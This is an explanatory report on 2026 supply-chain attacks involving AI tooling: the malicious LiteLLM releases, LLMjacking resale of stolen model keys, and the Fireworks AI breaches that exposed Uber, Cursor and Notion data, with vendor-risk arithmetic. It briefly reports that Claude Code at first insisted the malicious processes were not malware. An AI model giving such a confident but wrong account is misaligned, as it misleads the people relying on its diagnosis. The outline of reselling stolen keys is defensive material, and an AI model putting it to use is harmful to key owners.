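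A scanner does not need a publishing credential. If LiteLLM had run the scan in a separate environment, the altered Trivy could still have read the code, but it would not have found the credential needed to publish a new release.

It is still uncertain where the altered Trivy ran. *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* (Proulx, 2026) examined a sample of LiteLLM's build logs from March 19 to 24 and found only the clean version. The altered version may have run in a job outside the sample or on a developer's computer. LiteLLM and the package index that distributed the malicious releases both blame Trivy. Their explanation fits the timing, but neither has published evidence that identifies the machine where the altered version ran.

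Proulx also counted more than 230 secrets that the scanning job could read. Some were ordinary settings, such as time limits, but others were BerriAI's own keys for dozens of AI providers, which LiteLLM presumably needed to test its connections to them.

### The two malicious releases

The Python Package Index, or PyPI, is a public site from which developers install Python packages. On March 24, the attackers uploaded LiteLLM version 1.82.7 to PyPI at 10:39 UTC and version 1.82.8 at 10:52. Like the SolarWinds intruders, they left the stored source code unchanged, though a careful programmer might have noticed that GitHub listed no matching release.

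The malware in version 1.82.7 ran when a program loaded LiteLLM's gateway component. In 1.82.8, it ran whenever any Python program started on the machine, so a company that installed the package could lose its secrets even if it never used the package.

The malware collected environment variables, cloud logins, database passwords and the keys developers use to log in to other machines. It encrypted them and sent them to a web address resembling LiteLLM's. It also tried to install a hidden program that would regularly check for new instructions. On machines managed with Kubernetes, a system for running programs across a group of computers, it tried to read the whole group's secrets and spread to the other machines. Uninstalling LiteLLM was therefore not enough. The official advisory, OSV's *Two litellm versions published containing credential harvesting malware* (2026), told users to replace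 every credential the malware could have reached.

The malware was discovered because a mistake by the attackers made it keep starting new copies of itself. At 10:58, version 1.82.8 reached the laptop of Callum McMahon, an engineer at the AI company FutureSearch, where it started about 11,000 processes and made the laptop unusable. FutureSearch's *Catching the LiteLLM PyPI Attack* (2026) reproduces McMahon's conversation about the crash with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Claude at first insisted that the processes were not malware and had probably come from Claude Code itself. McMahon kept asking it to look further, and at 11:40 it identified the malicious file. Without the attackers' mistake, the malware might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

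By then the attackers also controlled Dholakia's GitHub account. An hour after someone posted a public warning on LiteLLM's GitHub page at 11:48, the attackers closed it. Proulx found that 293 of the 334 comments under the warning were stock phrases such as "Thanks for the tip!" Many came from what looked like real developers' accounts, which the attackers had probably stolen earlier. The attackers also made 70 of BerriAI's private repositories public in just over three minutes. Several were named after customers, including Adobe, and Proulx advised those customers to replace any credentials stored in them.

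### How long the releases were available

The malicious releases were available for longer than the estimates of about 40 minutes in LiteLLM's *Security Update* and 46 minutes in FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack*. McMahon downloaded version 1.82.8 again at 11:58, more than an hour after the attackers uploaded it, to confirm that PyPI was still distributing it.

PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, when the index blocked further downloads. This is the best figure because PyPI controls the downloads. It also fits McMahon's account. PyPI received its first report 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload. Counting from 10:39, that is 11:58, when McMahon emailed PyPI's security team. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* (2026) estimates about three hours, which is slightly too long.

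| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| March 19 | Attackers publish the altered Trivy |
| March 24, 10:39 | They upload LiteLLM 1.82.7 |
| 10:52 | They upload LiteLLM 1.82.8 |
| 11:58 | McMahon confirms that PyPI is still distributing the malware and reports it |
| About 13:11 | PyPI quarantines LiteLLM |
| By 16:00 | LiteLLM and PyPI have deleted both releases |
| March 30 | LiteLLM announces a clean new version |

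A company that searched its records for the malware over only the first 40 minutes would have missed nearly three quarters of the time the releases were available. LiteLLM did, however, tell users to check anything they had installed up to 16:00, a later cutoff than its own estimate implied.

PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the two releases. FutureSearch's lower count of 46,996 covers only a 46-minute period. Neither figure measures the number of victims, because an automated build system may download the same package hundreds of times a day, so one company can account for many downloads. Some people who installed 1.82.7 would never have loaded the component that contained the malware.

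### How a company could install LiteLLM without choosing it

A dependency is a package that a piece of software needs in order to run. Dependencies have their own dependencies, called indirect dependencies.

Suppose Owen installs answercheck, an invented package that tests whether an AI assistant's answers are accurate. Its developer used LiteLLM to connect to different models, so answercheck requires LiteLLM version 1.80 or later. The installer looks for the newest version that fits, which at noon on March 24 was 1.82.8. Owen typed only the name answercheck and may never have heard of LiteLLM, but the malware in that version can now read every secret his account can.

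Something similar happened at FutureSearch. The company did use LiteLLM on purpose, and McMahon's main project was restricted to an older, safe version. But a plugin in McMahon's code editor also needed LiteLLM. When the editor restarted the plugin, it downloaded the newest version along with dozens of other packages.

FutureSearch found 2,337 packages on PyPI that depend directly on LiteLLM, and 2,054 of them (88 percent) would have accepted a malicious version. SOCRadar (2026) names several well-known ones, including CrewAI and OpenHands, which developers use to build and run AI agents. Each package counts equally in the 88 percent, whether it has ten users or a million. Only people who installed one of these packages during the two and a half hours were at risk. But FutureSearch did not count packages that depend on LiteLLM through another package.

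Owen could have avoided the malware with a lock file, which records the exact version and checksum of every package a program uses, including the indirect ones. If he had made Fernhill's lock file on March 23, the installer would have fetched the same version of LiteLLM on March 24. PyPI estimates that 40 to 50 percent of LiteLLM installs had no such protection and took the latest version. Users of BerriAI's official ready-made copy of the gateway were protected because it pins its packages. But a lock file protects only the company that made it, so even if the developer of answercheck has one, it doesn't protect Owen.

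PyPI also recommends a cooldown, a setting that makes the installer ignore releases less than, for example, three days old. A cooldown of even one day would have skipped both malicious versions. Cooldowns can delay urgent security fixes, so companies need a way to make exceptions. They also work only if someone finds the malware during the wait. Researchers scan new packages for malware, but McMahon found the LiteLLM malware only because it had already run on the laptop and crashed it, which would not have happened that morning if every user had waited three days.

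LiteLLM has since pinned many of its build tools and now runs its security scans separately from publishing. It has also adopted Trusted Publishers, a PyPI feature that replaces the long-lived publishing credential with a short-lived one. FutureSearch argues that this would have prevented the attack. A stolen PyPI credential would soon have expired, but the attackers also controlled Dholakia's GitHub account and might have used it to start an official release.

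### Known victims and larger claims

LiteLLM confirmed that attackers had obtained its credentials and published the two releases. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) confirms that its engineer's machine was infected but describes the damage as minimal, with no user data lost. Most companies in FutureSearch's position had little reason to disclose an infection, so the real number of victims is probably far higher than the confirmed number.

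The victim that people most often connect with LiteLLM is Mercor, an AI recruitment company that confirmed a breach in the same month. The LiteLLM malware was built to collect credentials, but Mercor lost client information, so the thief would probably have had to use a stolen credential to get into another of Mercor's systems. The other companies replaced their keys to prevent this kind of access.

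*Shai-Hulud hackers* (Cluley, 2026) lists OpenAI among the victims of TeamPCP's campaign. The campaign involved many packages besides LiteLLM, so this doesn't mean OpenAI installed the malicious LiteLLM. Shai-Hulud is the group's self-spreading malware. In May 2026, a related attack called Mini Shai-Hulud infected more than 170 npm packages and the Python package of the AI company Mistral, according to LiteLLM (2026). Someone also published the malware's source code that month, so some later infections may not have been TeamPCP's work.

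The larger figures count different things:

| Figure | What it counts | Who gives it |
|---|---|---|
| Over 119,000 | Downloads of the two LiteLLM releases | PyPI |
| Over 1,000 organizations | Potentially compromised in the whole TeamPCP campaign | Australian police |
| Over 500,000 credentials | Stolen in the whole campaign, as an estimate | Australian police |
| Over 2,500 companies | Potentially exposed through their build systems | CloudSEK |
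| At least 3,800 repositories | Code at GitHub that TeamPCP said it had compromised | TeamPCP |

The police estimates come from iTnews' *Two Aussies alleged to be "principal participants" of TeamPCP hacking group*. The security company CloudSEK published its figure in August 2026, along with a tool for checking whether a company is on the list. CloudSEK sells monitoring for this kind of exposure, so a large number helps its business.

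Krebs (2026), in *Two Alleged ‘TeamPCP’ Hackers Arrested in Australia*, writes that the attack on LiteLLM took secrets from the 2,500 organizations. CloudSEK itself says only that they were exposed, which is a weaker claim. SOCRadar also explains that the data covers five days of collection starting with the altered Trivy, so some of the 2,500 may have run Trivy and never installed LiteLLM.

### The arrests

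On August 26, 2026, Australian police charged two men from Western Australia, aged 21 and 23, after an investigation with the FBI. *Australia charges two men for TeamPCP supply-chain hacking spree* (Martin, 2026) reports that they face a combined 14 charges, and that police allege both were "principal participants" and were paid by TeamPCP in cryptocurrency. The younger man's charges include unauthorized modification of data and dealing with the proceeds of crime, and the older man faces six related charges.

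Krebs had been in contact with the 21-year-old since June and says the man called himself the group's spokesperson. His arrest may not stop the attacks. Google's Austin Larsen, who also tracked the Drift thefts, told Krebs that TeamPCP was a loose community of skilled people, not a crew with a single operator. The group had also been recruiting. After the malware's source code appeared online in May, TeamPCP offered $1,000 to whoever used it to infect the most widely downloaded packages, and said it would pay much more for useful access.

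Even after the charges, a key that the malware copied in March still works until its owner cancels it, and anyone who bought a copy could use it.

### How thieves use and resell model access

The simplest form of LLMjacking is for a thief to run models on a stolen key. Selling the access to other people brings in more money, and it works roughly like this:

1. The thief sends a very small request with each stolen key to find out whether it still works and which models it can use.
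2. The thief puts the working keys on a server.
3. Buyers pay the thief and send their prompts to the server, which attaches a stolen key to each one and forwards it to the AI provider.
4. When an owner cancels a key, the server switches to another.

The thief's server is a gateway much like Fernhill's, and holding many keys helps it for the same reason. If Fernhill cancels its key, the buyers may not notice. In a lawsuit filed in December 2024, Microsoft accused a group of running such a service with keys taken from customers of its Azure OpenAI service.

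Some buyers want a low price. Others live in countries where the provider doesn't sell its models, or want to hide who they are. The provider sees all their prompts arriving from Fernhill's account. If a buyer asks a model for help with a fraud, the provider may suspend Fernhill, which would then have to explain that it had not sent the request.

Thieves can also get provider keys from services that store them for users. In October 2026, a breach at OpenCode Console, a web service for users of the AI coding tool OpenCode, may have exposed the provider keys of 1.4 percent of its users. Deleting the service's copies of the keys doesn't disable the stolen copies, so each user has to cancel the key at the provider that issued it, as some of Drift's customers had to do in 2025. A user who misses the warning may first learn of the theft from a bill.

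### What limits the bill

The cost of a stolen key depends on how fast the thief can spend and how long the owner takes to notice. Suppose a thief starts selling access through Fernhill's key at 6 p.m. on a Friday, and the buyers run up $2,000 an hour in AI model charges. Owen sees the charges at 9 a.m. on Monday and cancels the key at once. After 63 hours of use, Fernhill's account has run up $126,000.

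Suppose Fernhill had set a monthly spending cap of $10,000 and had already spent $4,000 of it. The thief's buyers would reach the cap after three hours and cost Fernhill $6,000. Ruth's assistant would also stop working on Friday evening and stay off until Owen canceled the stolen key and raised the cap. The cap would prevent most of a large bill but interrupt service, which is usually a good trade for a small company. A hospital that relied on the assistant might prefer to risk the bill.

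Owen should check that the cap stops requests. Some services only send an email when spending passes the limit, and nobody at Fernhill may read it at 9 p.m. on a Friday.

Separate keys reduce the interruption. If Fernhill uses one key for Ruth's assistant and another for its developers' experiments, with a cap on each, a thief who steals the developers' key can't use up the money set aside for the assistant. Owen can cap the developers' key at $20 a day, because nobody's work depends on it. The keys need to be on separate machines, though, because the LiteLLM malware collected everything it could find on a machine and would have taken both.

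Restricting the keys to approved network addresses would also stop attackers from reselling them through another server, unless the attackers could send requests through the malware's hidden program on Fernhill's server.

These limits apply only to the AI keys. The same malware would also have copied Fernhill's database password, and a spending cap would not limit how many conversations a thief could read with it.

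## One model-hosting company, three affected customers: Fireworks AI

The LiteLLM malware copied keys from machines that companies ran themselves. Companies also give keys, and often a lot of data, to the inference providers that run AI models for them. In October 2026, intruders twice broke into systems used by one such provider, Fireworks AI. Three of its customers lost data as a result: Uber, the AI coding tool Cursor and the workspace app Notion.

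Fireworks mainly runs open models, which anyone may download and use. It has more than 10,000 customers, and investors valued it at $17.5 billion in July, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026).

### What an inference provider holds

An inference provider needs only a prompt and an account to bill in order to answer a question. If Fernhill bought only inference and the provider kept no logs, a thief who copied the provider's files would find little about Fernhill except its invoices. But many providers also train and test models for their customers, and they need much more from the customer to do that.

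Suppose Fernhill wants a small, cheap model that is good at reading tax letters:

1. Owen collects 5,000 old questions that the assistant answered well. He uploads them to the provider, or leaves them in Fernhill's own cloud storage and gives the provider a key to it.
2. The provider trains an open model on the questions. This changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. The provider saves unfinished versions along the way, so that a crash doesn't waste the whole run.
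3. A program that Owen wrote scores the new model's answers. It asks a larger model for a second opinion, so it needs one of Fernhill's API keys.
4. Fernhill later has the provider sort thousands of saved chats by topic, to learn what accountants ask about most.

The provider now has Ruth's questions, the plumber's letter, a partly trained model and at least one key that works outside the provider's systems.

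Fireworks AI tells customers in its documentation to keep the credentials for step 3 in its secrets store and refer to them by environment variable name. This keeps the credentials out of the program, but it also means Fireworks holds many customers' credentials, much as Drift held many customers' OAuth tokens.

### The two break-ins

Fireworks published a bulletin about the first break-in on October 9 and a much more detailed one on November 9. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) summarizes both.

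| | First break-in | Second break-in |
|---|---|---|
| How the intruder got in | With internal Fireworks credentials | Through a cloud company that hosted Fireworks' development machines |
| When Fireworks noticed | October 6 | October 24, the day it happened |
| What the intruder reached | Account and billing information and, for a limited set of customers, secrets, datasets and incomplete models | Tens of thousands of files, some with customer data, according to an unnamed source |
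| What remains unexplained | How the intruder got the credentials | Why development machines gave access to customer data |

In its first bulletin, Fireworks said that the intruder had reached environment variables, including API keys and tokens, used in evaluation jobs like the one in step 3. It said it had no evidence yet that anyone had reached customers' models, datasets or training data. A month later, it had found that the intruder had reached some customers' datasets and incomplete models. The first statement may have been accurate, but it came only three days after the discovery, and a customer who read it as an all-clear would have been wrong.

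*Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report on the second bulletin, lists addresses, invoices and account balances among the billing information. Fireworks does not store card numbers. It reported no impact on its main service for answering prompts, which does not keep prompts by default. That protected customers who only sent prompts, but not those who had stored datasets or keys with Fireworks.

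The second break-in began at one of Fireworks' own vendors, a cloud company that had a security incident on October 23. The next day, an intruder used that incident to reach the development machines and run what Fireworks calls an "unauthorized workload", meaning a computing job. Fireworks has said that the job affected more customer data but has not otherwise explained what it did.

Fireworks AI describes fairly strict controls in its security documentation. Few employees can access the production systems that serve customers, and the company logs their access. Development machines are usually separate from production and often have looser rules because engineers need to experiment on them. This is reasonable as long as the development machines hold no customer data and no credentials for accessing it.

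Fireworks has since replaced credentials, removed unneeded permissions and tightened network access. It also temporarily stopped customers from uploading and downloading datasets themselves. According to 杨's report, Fireworks saw no successful intrusion into its customer-facing systems after October 25, four days before the attack on Cursor's users.

### Uber: 149,346 people and no alert

People who drive or deliver for Uber in the United States may have to upload a photo of their driver's license. Uber had set up cloud storage for a vendor and put license images and text extracted from them there. On October 7, someone used the vendor's credentials to access the storage. The data included names, home addresses, dates of birth and license numbers, though perhaps not all of these for every person.

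Uber did not name the vendor in its notice to affected people. TechCrunch identified it as Fireworks, according to Claims Journal's *Uber Says US Drivers' License Data Stolen in Data Breach* (2026). The dates also match, since Uber's vendor reported stolen internal credentials on the day Fireworks published its first bulletin. Uber has not explained what Fireworks did with the licenses. The extracted text suggests Uber was using a model to read them.

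Early reports gave much lower numbers. Stan (2026), in *Uber driver licence data stolen via Fireworks AI*, counted nearly 7,900 people from the state filings available by then. Lazzaroni (2026), in *Uber*, found the national total of 149,346 in a filing that Texas recorded on November 13. Lazzaroni also lists counts for six states, from 1,071 in Vermont to 4,296 in Texas. The figures for South Carolina, Massachusetts and Rhode Island add up to 7,870, so the early reports had probably counted only those three states. The notices went to people who had worked through Uber's platforms, and there is no sign that the thief took passengers' data.

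Uber's security team was monitoring the storage, but no alert went off. Uber told the Iowa authorities that the intruder had used valid credentials and routes Uber had already approved for Fireworks, so the theft looked like the vendor's normal activity.

This explanation is only partly satisfying, because software can also watch for unusual amounts of copying. WorkOS had no such alert either, but an employee happened to notice the heavy use. Uber has not said whether the thief copied the licenses quickly, or slowly enough to pass for normal work. Restricting access to approved network addresses, as Okta did, might not have helped Uber, since the mention of approved routes may mean the intruder came through Fireworks' own systems.

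Uber had limited the credentials to the storage it made for the vendor, so they did not work for its other systems, according to CyberSec24's *Uber Breach Exposes 149,346 Driver’s License Records* (2026). When Fireworks reported the theft on October 9, Uber cut the connection and replaced the related credentials. It had found no misuse of the data by November 10 and offered the affected people free credit monitoring. Replacing credentials does not stop a thief from using a photo of a license, which stays useful for years.

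Fireworks found the misuse of its credentials on October 6 and began containing it, but the thief opened Uber's storage on October 7. A warning on October 6 might have let Uber cut the connection before the theft. Fireworks may not have known by then which customers' storage the stolen credentials could open, but it could have asked every customer to suspend its keys without knowing that. Such a request would have interrupted many customers who turned out to be safe, which is presumably why companies hesitate to send one.

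Michal Komorski, a former Uber driver from Illinois, filed a proposed class action on November 17, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fireworks AI Sued Over Uber Driver Data Breach* (2026). He sued only Fireworks, whereas the first Mixpanel suit named both Mixpanel and its customer, OpenAI. Komorski alleges that Fireworks was responsible for controlling access to the storage and failed to protect it properly. But Uber says that it built the storage and that its own security team monitored it, so the court may have to decide who was responsible for noticing the thief.

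Komorski no longer drives for Uber. If his license was among the stolen images, Uber had kept it where a vendor could open it even after he left.

### Cursor: from a read-only key to a false extension

Cursor makes a code editor with an AI agent that can read files, change them and run commands. It kept traces of some agent sessions in cloud storage and issued Fireworks a key to read them. Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, published on November 13, describes what followed:

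1. An attacker obtained the key from Fireworks and copied the traces. They were mostly from 2025 and came from users who had not turned on Privacy Mode, a setting that keeps their prompts and code out of training.
2. A small number of the traces contained working credentials that Cursor had failed to remove.
3. With these, the attacker got into several online tools that Cursor used. They held archived source code, emails, customer support records and some credentials that users had sent to the support team.
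4. One of the stolen credentials let the attacker change files in Cursor's extension marketplace, where users download add-ons for the editor.
5. On October 29, the attacker replaced copies of Anthropic's Claude Code extension with malicious ones.

The key from step 1 was read-only, so it could not change anything at Cursor. But the attacker used it to find credentials, which eventually led to one that could make changes there. A company that judged the key only by its permissions would have rated it fairly harmless.

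To speed up downloads, Cursor keeps copies of extensions from Open VSX, a public collection, and the attacker altered only those copies. The original extension that Anthropic published contained nothing malicious, so inspecting it would not have revealed the attack.

Cursor's *Security notice*, posted the same day, reports that the marketplace offered the false extension from about 2:27 a.m. to 1:35 p.m. Pacific time. At most 5,000 users received it. The malware sent the attacker the user's name, the computer's name and the names of the computer's environment variables, but not their values. It also tried to let the attacker log in remotely, but mistakes in the code made this fail on most machines, so the attacker could probably have controlled far fewer than 5,000 computers. Uninstalling the extension might not remove the malware, which left behind programs that kept running.

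Cursor's first notice mentioned only version 2.1.313 of the extension, and the company said it had no evidence that other versions were affected. Two weeks later it also listed 2.1.312. A developer with that version could reasonably have concluded from the first notice that there was nothing to check.

Cursor found that the stolen data included traces from fewer than 0.05 percent of its users and API credentials belonging to fewer than 0.01 percent of its customers. It did not say how many users or customers that was. For every million users, 0.05 percent would be 500 people, whose prompts and code may have been stolen.

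After the attack, Cursor stopped using Fireworks to run models, replaced every credential its internal systems used and asked other companies to revoke the exposed keys they had issued. It also acknowledged that the incident involved data it had shared, credentials it had issued and systems it ran. OpenAI had been less direct about its own part in the Mixpanel theft.

### Why agent traces contain secrets

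Suppose Fernhill's program can't connect to its database, and Owen asks a coding agent to find out why. The agent opens a settings file, runs the program and reads the error message, which includes the full database address with the password in it. The agent tries to connect to that address itself, notices a spelling mistake, corrects it and tries again. Then it tells Owen that it fixed a typo.

Owen may never have seen the password on his screen. But a language model chooses each step by reading the text of earlier steps, so the agent's software sent the model everything it had found, including the settings file and the error message. If the company that makes the agent saves the session, the password is now in the trace.

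A rule against pasting secrets might have kept some keys out of the support cases in the Drift theft, but it has little effect on an agent, which collects text from any file or program it can open. The more access a developer gives the agent, the more secrets may end up in its traces.

A trace can also be more useful to a thief than a list of passwords. Owen's trace shows which database the password opens, what that database contains, and that the final login worked.

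The usual precautions against leaked secrets may not cover traces. Even if Fernhill kept every key in an environment variable and scanned its code for any that slipped through, the password would still be in another company's storage. Cursor has added secret scanning to all its code repositories and is extending it to other internal data.

Companies have good reason to keep traces, because a trace records which steps led to a working repair and can help train a better agent. Cursor says it had permission to use the stolen traces for training. Training works better with many examples, so companies have an incentive to keep traces for a long time and, if a vendor does the training, to share them.

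It could remove secrets from the traces first, as Cursor apparently tried to do, but software easily misses ordinary passwords. Cursor's figures suggest that it removed most of the credentials or that few traces contained any. Neither was enough, because the attacker needed only one working credential.

Most of the traces dated from 2025, so some of those credentials may have been ten months old or more when the attacker tried them. Fernhill could replace its keys every three months, which would make most of the secrets in its old traces useless. The attacker opened tools that Cursor itself used, so at least some of the credentials probably came from Cursor employees' sessions, though Cursor has not confirmed this.

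### Notion: chats without names

Notion sells software for keeping a company's notes and documents, with a built-in AI assistant. It used Fireworks to run open models and to sort chats for Insights, a feature that shows customers how their staff use the assistant. According to Notion (2026), the stolen data included chat transcripts from fewer than 1 percent of its workspaces, each of which is usually one company or team.

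Fireworks told Notion on the evening of November 2 that intruders had accessed a small set of data. The early information was that this was invented test data and included no customer data, so Notion at first had no reason to warn anyone. Notion's advisory is unclear about whether this information came from Fireworks or was Notion's own conclusion. Notion still disconnected from Fireworks by the next morning, and on November 4 it deleted everything it had stored there. This was a sensible precaution, but it could not affect any copy the intruders already had.

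On November 6 Fireworks told Notion that the intruders might have accessed customer data after all. It confirmed the final dataset on November 8, and Notion contacted affected customers the next day.

For the vast majority of affected workspaces, the transcripts had no label showing who had written them or which workspace they came from. But removing labels protects chats less than it would have protected Mixpanel's click records, because people put names in what they write. If Ruth asked Notion's assistant to draft a letter about Hartley Plumbing's late VAT penalty, a thief could identify the plumber without knowing anything about Ruth.

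The transcripts also left out the results of tool calls, the text an assistant fetches from files and other apps. Many of the secrets in an agent trace would be in those results. A Notion user could still have typed a password into a chat, and Notion told affected customers to replace any passwords they had pasted.

### Who told whom, and when

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| October 6 | Fireworks finds misuse of its internal credentials |
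| October 7 | An intruder opens Uber's storage |
| October 9 | Fireworks notifies Uber and publishes its first bulletin |
| October 13 | Uber confirms that the intruder accessed personal information |
| October 24 | An intruder enters Fireworks' development machines |
| October 29 | Cursor's marketplace offers the false extension; Cursor posts a notice |
| October 30 | Cursor begins notifying affected users directly |
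| November 1 | Cursor blocks the last attacker activity it has seen |
| November 2 | Fireworks notifies Notion |
| November 6 | Fireworks tells Notion that customer data may be involved |
| November 9 | Notion contacts affected customers; Fireworks publishes its second bulletin |
| November 10 | Uber's notice to affected people |
| November 13 | Cursor publishes its full account |

The delays at each stage were very different:

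| | Uber | Cursor | Notion |
|---|---|---|---|
| From October 6 until Fireworks notified the customer | 3 days | Not published | 27 days |
| From then until the customer notified those affected | 32 days | Not published | 7 days |
| From October 6 until those affected heard | 35 days | 24 days for the first direct notices | 34 days |

If the intruder took Notion's data on October 24, Fireworks notified Notion after 9 days rather than 27, and Notion's customers heard after 16 days.

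Uber's drivers and Notion's customers waited about equally long. Fireworks told Uber almost immediately, and Uber confirmed the theft four days later but took another four weeks to send its notice. It probably spent some of that time identifying nearly 150,000 people and complying with many states' rules. Notion heard late, but it warned its customers three days after learning that their data might be involved. It could reach them by email, and it let them read the stolen chats in their own workspaces.

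Cursor says it detected the attacker through its own monitoring, but does not say when, or whether Fireworks had already warned it. If the attacker took Cursor's key in the first break-in, Cursor could have cancelled it on October 9, when Fireworks announced that someone had accessed customers' keys. But Fireworks described those as secrets for evaluation jobs, so Cursor may not have thought the key to its traces was at risk.

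### One intruder or several

No public statement confirms that a single intrusion was behind all three thefts, as David notes, though news reports often attribute them to one attacker and may be right. Only Uber has said when its data was stolen, and that date places the theft in the first break-in. Cursor traces its incident to a key that Fireworks exposed but doesn't say which break-in exposed it. Notion first heard from Fireworks nine days after the second break-in, which is weak evidence that its chats were taken then.

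Fireworks blames a financially motivated group that sells stolen access to AI models, a practice known as LLMjacking. Bot Mutiny's *Fireworks AI Breach Exposed Uber Driver Licenses* (2026) notes that the outlet could not verify this claim. The attribution may also cover only the early October break-in. The Bloomberg article that Claims Journal republished links the group to that break-in and reports that Fireworks did not identify anyone responsible for the second.

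The motive fits some of the evidence better than the rest. A group that resells model access would want the API keys in customers' evaluation jobs. It would have less use for driver's licenses, and it wouldn't need to plant malware on developers' computers, although those computers often hold AI keys too. More than one group may have been involved. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reports Google's finding that some groups in this business specialize in breaking in and pass the access to others, who make money from it.

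Fireworks' investigation is still open. Until the company explains which data was taken in each break-in, a customer can't use the dates of the break-ins to decide which of its keys are safe, and has to replace every key that Fireworks could have held on either date.

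## How integrations add risk and what limits the damage

Every vendor gives attackers one more company to break into, but some vendors can expose far more than others. Simple arithmetic helps a company compare how much risk comes from the number of vendors and how much comes from what each one can expose, even if it has to guess some of the numbers.

### The chance that at least one vendor has a breach

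Suppose, using invented numbers, that Fernhill has 50 vendors, counting every app its staff have connected, and each has a 2 percent chance of a breach in any year. Each vendor has a 98 percent chance of avoiding a breach that year, so the chance that all 50 avoid one is 0.98 to the 50th power, or about 36 percent. That leaves about a 64 percent chance that at least one has a breach.

For n vendors that each have a probability p of a breach, the formula is:

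1 − (1 − p)^n

The chance of at least one vendor breach is 18 percent with 10 vendors and 33 percent with 20. Dropping a few vendors would gain Fernhill little, since even with 40 the chance would be 55 percent. A vendor breach may also do Fernhill no harm, just as the SolarWinds breach did no harm to most of the customers it exposed.

The formula is exact only if all vendors are equally risky and their breaches are unrelated. Related breaches matter much more than unequal risks, which make little difference. If 45 vendors had a 1 percent chance of a breach and five had an 11 percent chance, the average would still be 2 percent, and the result would rise only from 63.6 to 64.5 percent.

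### Vendors that share a supplier

Suppose all 50 vendors keep their data with the same storage company. Each vendor has a 1 percent chance of a breach of its own, and there is a 1 percent chance that someone breaks into the storage company and reaches the data of all 50. Each vendor's total risk is still almost exactly 2 percent.

The chance of at least one breach falls to 40 percent, because some breaches now happen together. But in about one year in 100, Fernhill loses whatever all 50 vendors hold. If the breaches were unrelated, even five in the same year would happen only about once in 300 years. The simple formula overstates how often Fernhill will have a year with a breach and greatly understates how much it could lose in one.

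In 2024, one criminal group attacked about 165 organizations through their accounts with the data storage company Snowflake, according to Verizon (2025). The group used stolen credentials rather than breaching Snowflake itself in the usual sense, and Snowflake did not require multifactor authentication. Once the group had built tools for finding accounts and copying their data, it could use them on one customer after another.

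Braintrust, which helps companies test AI products, stored many customers' keys for AI providers. After a breach, Braintrust knew of one affected customer, and three others reported suspicious jumps in their AI use, according to the news site SecurityWeek. Braintrust warned every customer with stored keys. Jaime Blasco of Nudge Security thought these customers probably included Box, Cloudflare, Dropbox, Notion and Stripe.

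A customer may not know which suppliers its vendors share. Fireworks' customers had not chosen the cloud company through which the second intruder entered. An attack on a shared supplier can also stop work at many businesses at once. Verizon cites the ransomware attacks on Change Healthcare, CDK Global and Blue Yonder, which caused long interruptions for companies that relied on their software.

There are also good arguments for sharing a supplier. A large supplier can afford better security than 50 small vendors, and it can fix a weakness for everyone at once. After the thefts, Snowflake changed its policies to push customers toward safer settings. In a later sample of companies' cloud accounts, Verizon found that 14 percent of organizations had a Snowflake administrator account without multifactor authentication, compared with 37 percent for cloud infrastructure services.

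Using two suppliers limits the damage from a breach only if Fernhill divides the data between them. If each held half of Fernhill's customers' conversations, a breach of one supplier would expose only that half. Giving each a full copy would better protect Fernhill against an outage, but a thief could then steal everything from either supplier.

### How much each vendor could cost

Counting vendors gives no idea of how much Fernhill would lose. For that, it can multiply each vendor's chance of a breach by the loss that the vendor's reach would allow, then add up the results. Reach means everything an attacker could read, change or log in to after taking over the vendor. If vendor 1 has probability p₁ and loss L₁, and so on, the formula is:

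Expected loss = p₁L₁ + p₂L₂ + … + pₙLₙ

Suppose Fernhill compares three vendors, all equally likely to have a breach:

| Vendor | Reach | Chance of a breach | Loss | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Page analytics | Clicks and user IDs | 2% | $100,000 | $2,000 |
| Newsletter service | Names and email addresses | 2% | $150,000 | $3,000 |
| Chat agent | Every support case in the CRM | 2% | $2,000,000 | $40,000 |

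The total expected loss is $45,000 a year. If Fernhill dropped the analytics and newsletter vendors, it would reduce that total by $5,000. If it instead kept all three vendors and stopped the chat agent from reading old support cases, the possible loss from the chat agent's vendor might fall to $400,000. The expected loss from that vendor would then be $8,000 a year, and the total would be $13,000.

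Someone who only counted vendors would instead drop two of them, because that cuts the chance of at least one breach from 5.9 to 2 percent, while narrowing the chat agent's access doesn't change it.

The result also holds up fairly well if Fernhill's estimates are wrong. At a 2 percent chance of a breach, narrowing the chat agent's access saves more than dropping the other two vendors if it cuts the possible loss by more than $250,000. If the possible loss were only $400,000, a fifth of Fernhill's $2 million estimate, the same 80 percent reduction would still cut it by $320,000.

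Shared suppliers don't affect this total, because averages add up whether or not the breaches are related. If two vendors held the same data, though, Fernhill might count one loss twice. The average also doesn't show how much losses vary from year to year. In most years Fernhill would lose nothing to these vendors, but in about one year in 50 it would lose $2 million through the chat agent, which might bankrupt it. A small company may therefore reasonably spend more on preventing its largest loss than the average suggests.

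Published averages are a poor substitute for estimating the loss from each vendor. Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026) reports that IBM put the average cost of a data breach at $6 million in 2026, up from $4.99 million a year earlier. If Fernhill used $6 million for all three vendors, the analytics service would look as dangerous as the chat agent. But Fernhill's own estimate leaves out what a breach costs Ruth or the plumber unless they make Fernhill pay.

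### Why third parties now appear in 48 percent of breaches

The 48 percent in Verizon's 2026 report is the best current figure for the share of breaches involving a third party, but it can't be used as p in these formulas. In an appendix, the risk expert Tony Martin-Vegue warns against reading such shares as probabilities. They cover only organizations that noticed a breach and ended up in the data, not those that had none.

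The share rose from 9 percent in the year before Verizon's *2024 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2024) introduced the measure to 30 percent in the 2025 edition. Attackers may well be using vendors more often, but at least three other things could have raised the figure.

The largest is probably software flaws. Verizon's analysts counted attacks on flaws in software the victim runs, though they called that choice controversial. They included these attacks because software makers may have too little incentive to fix their products, and customers suffer the results.

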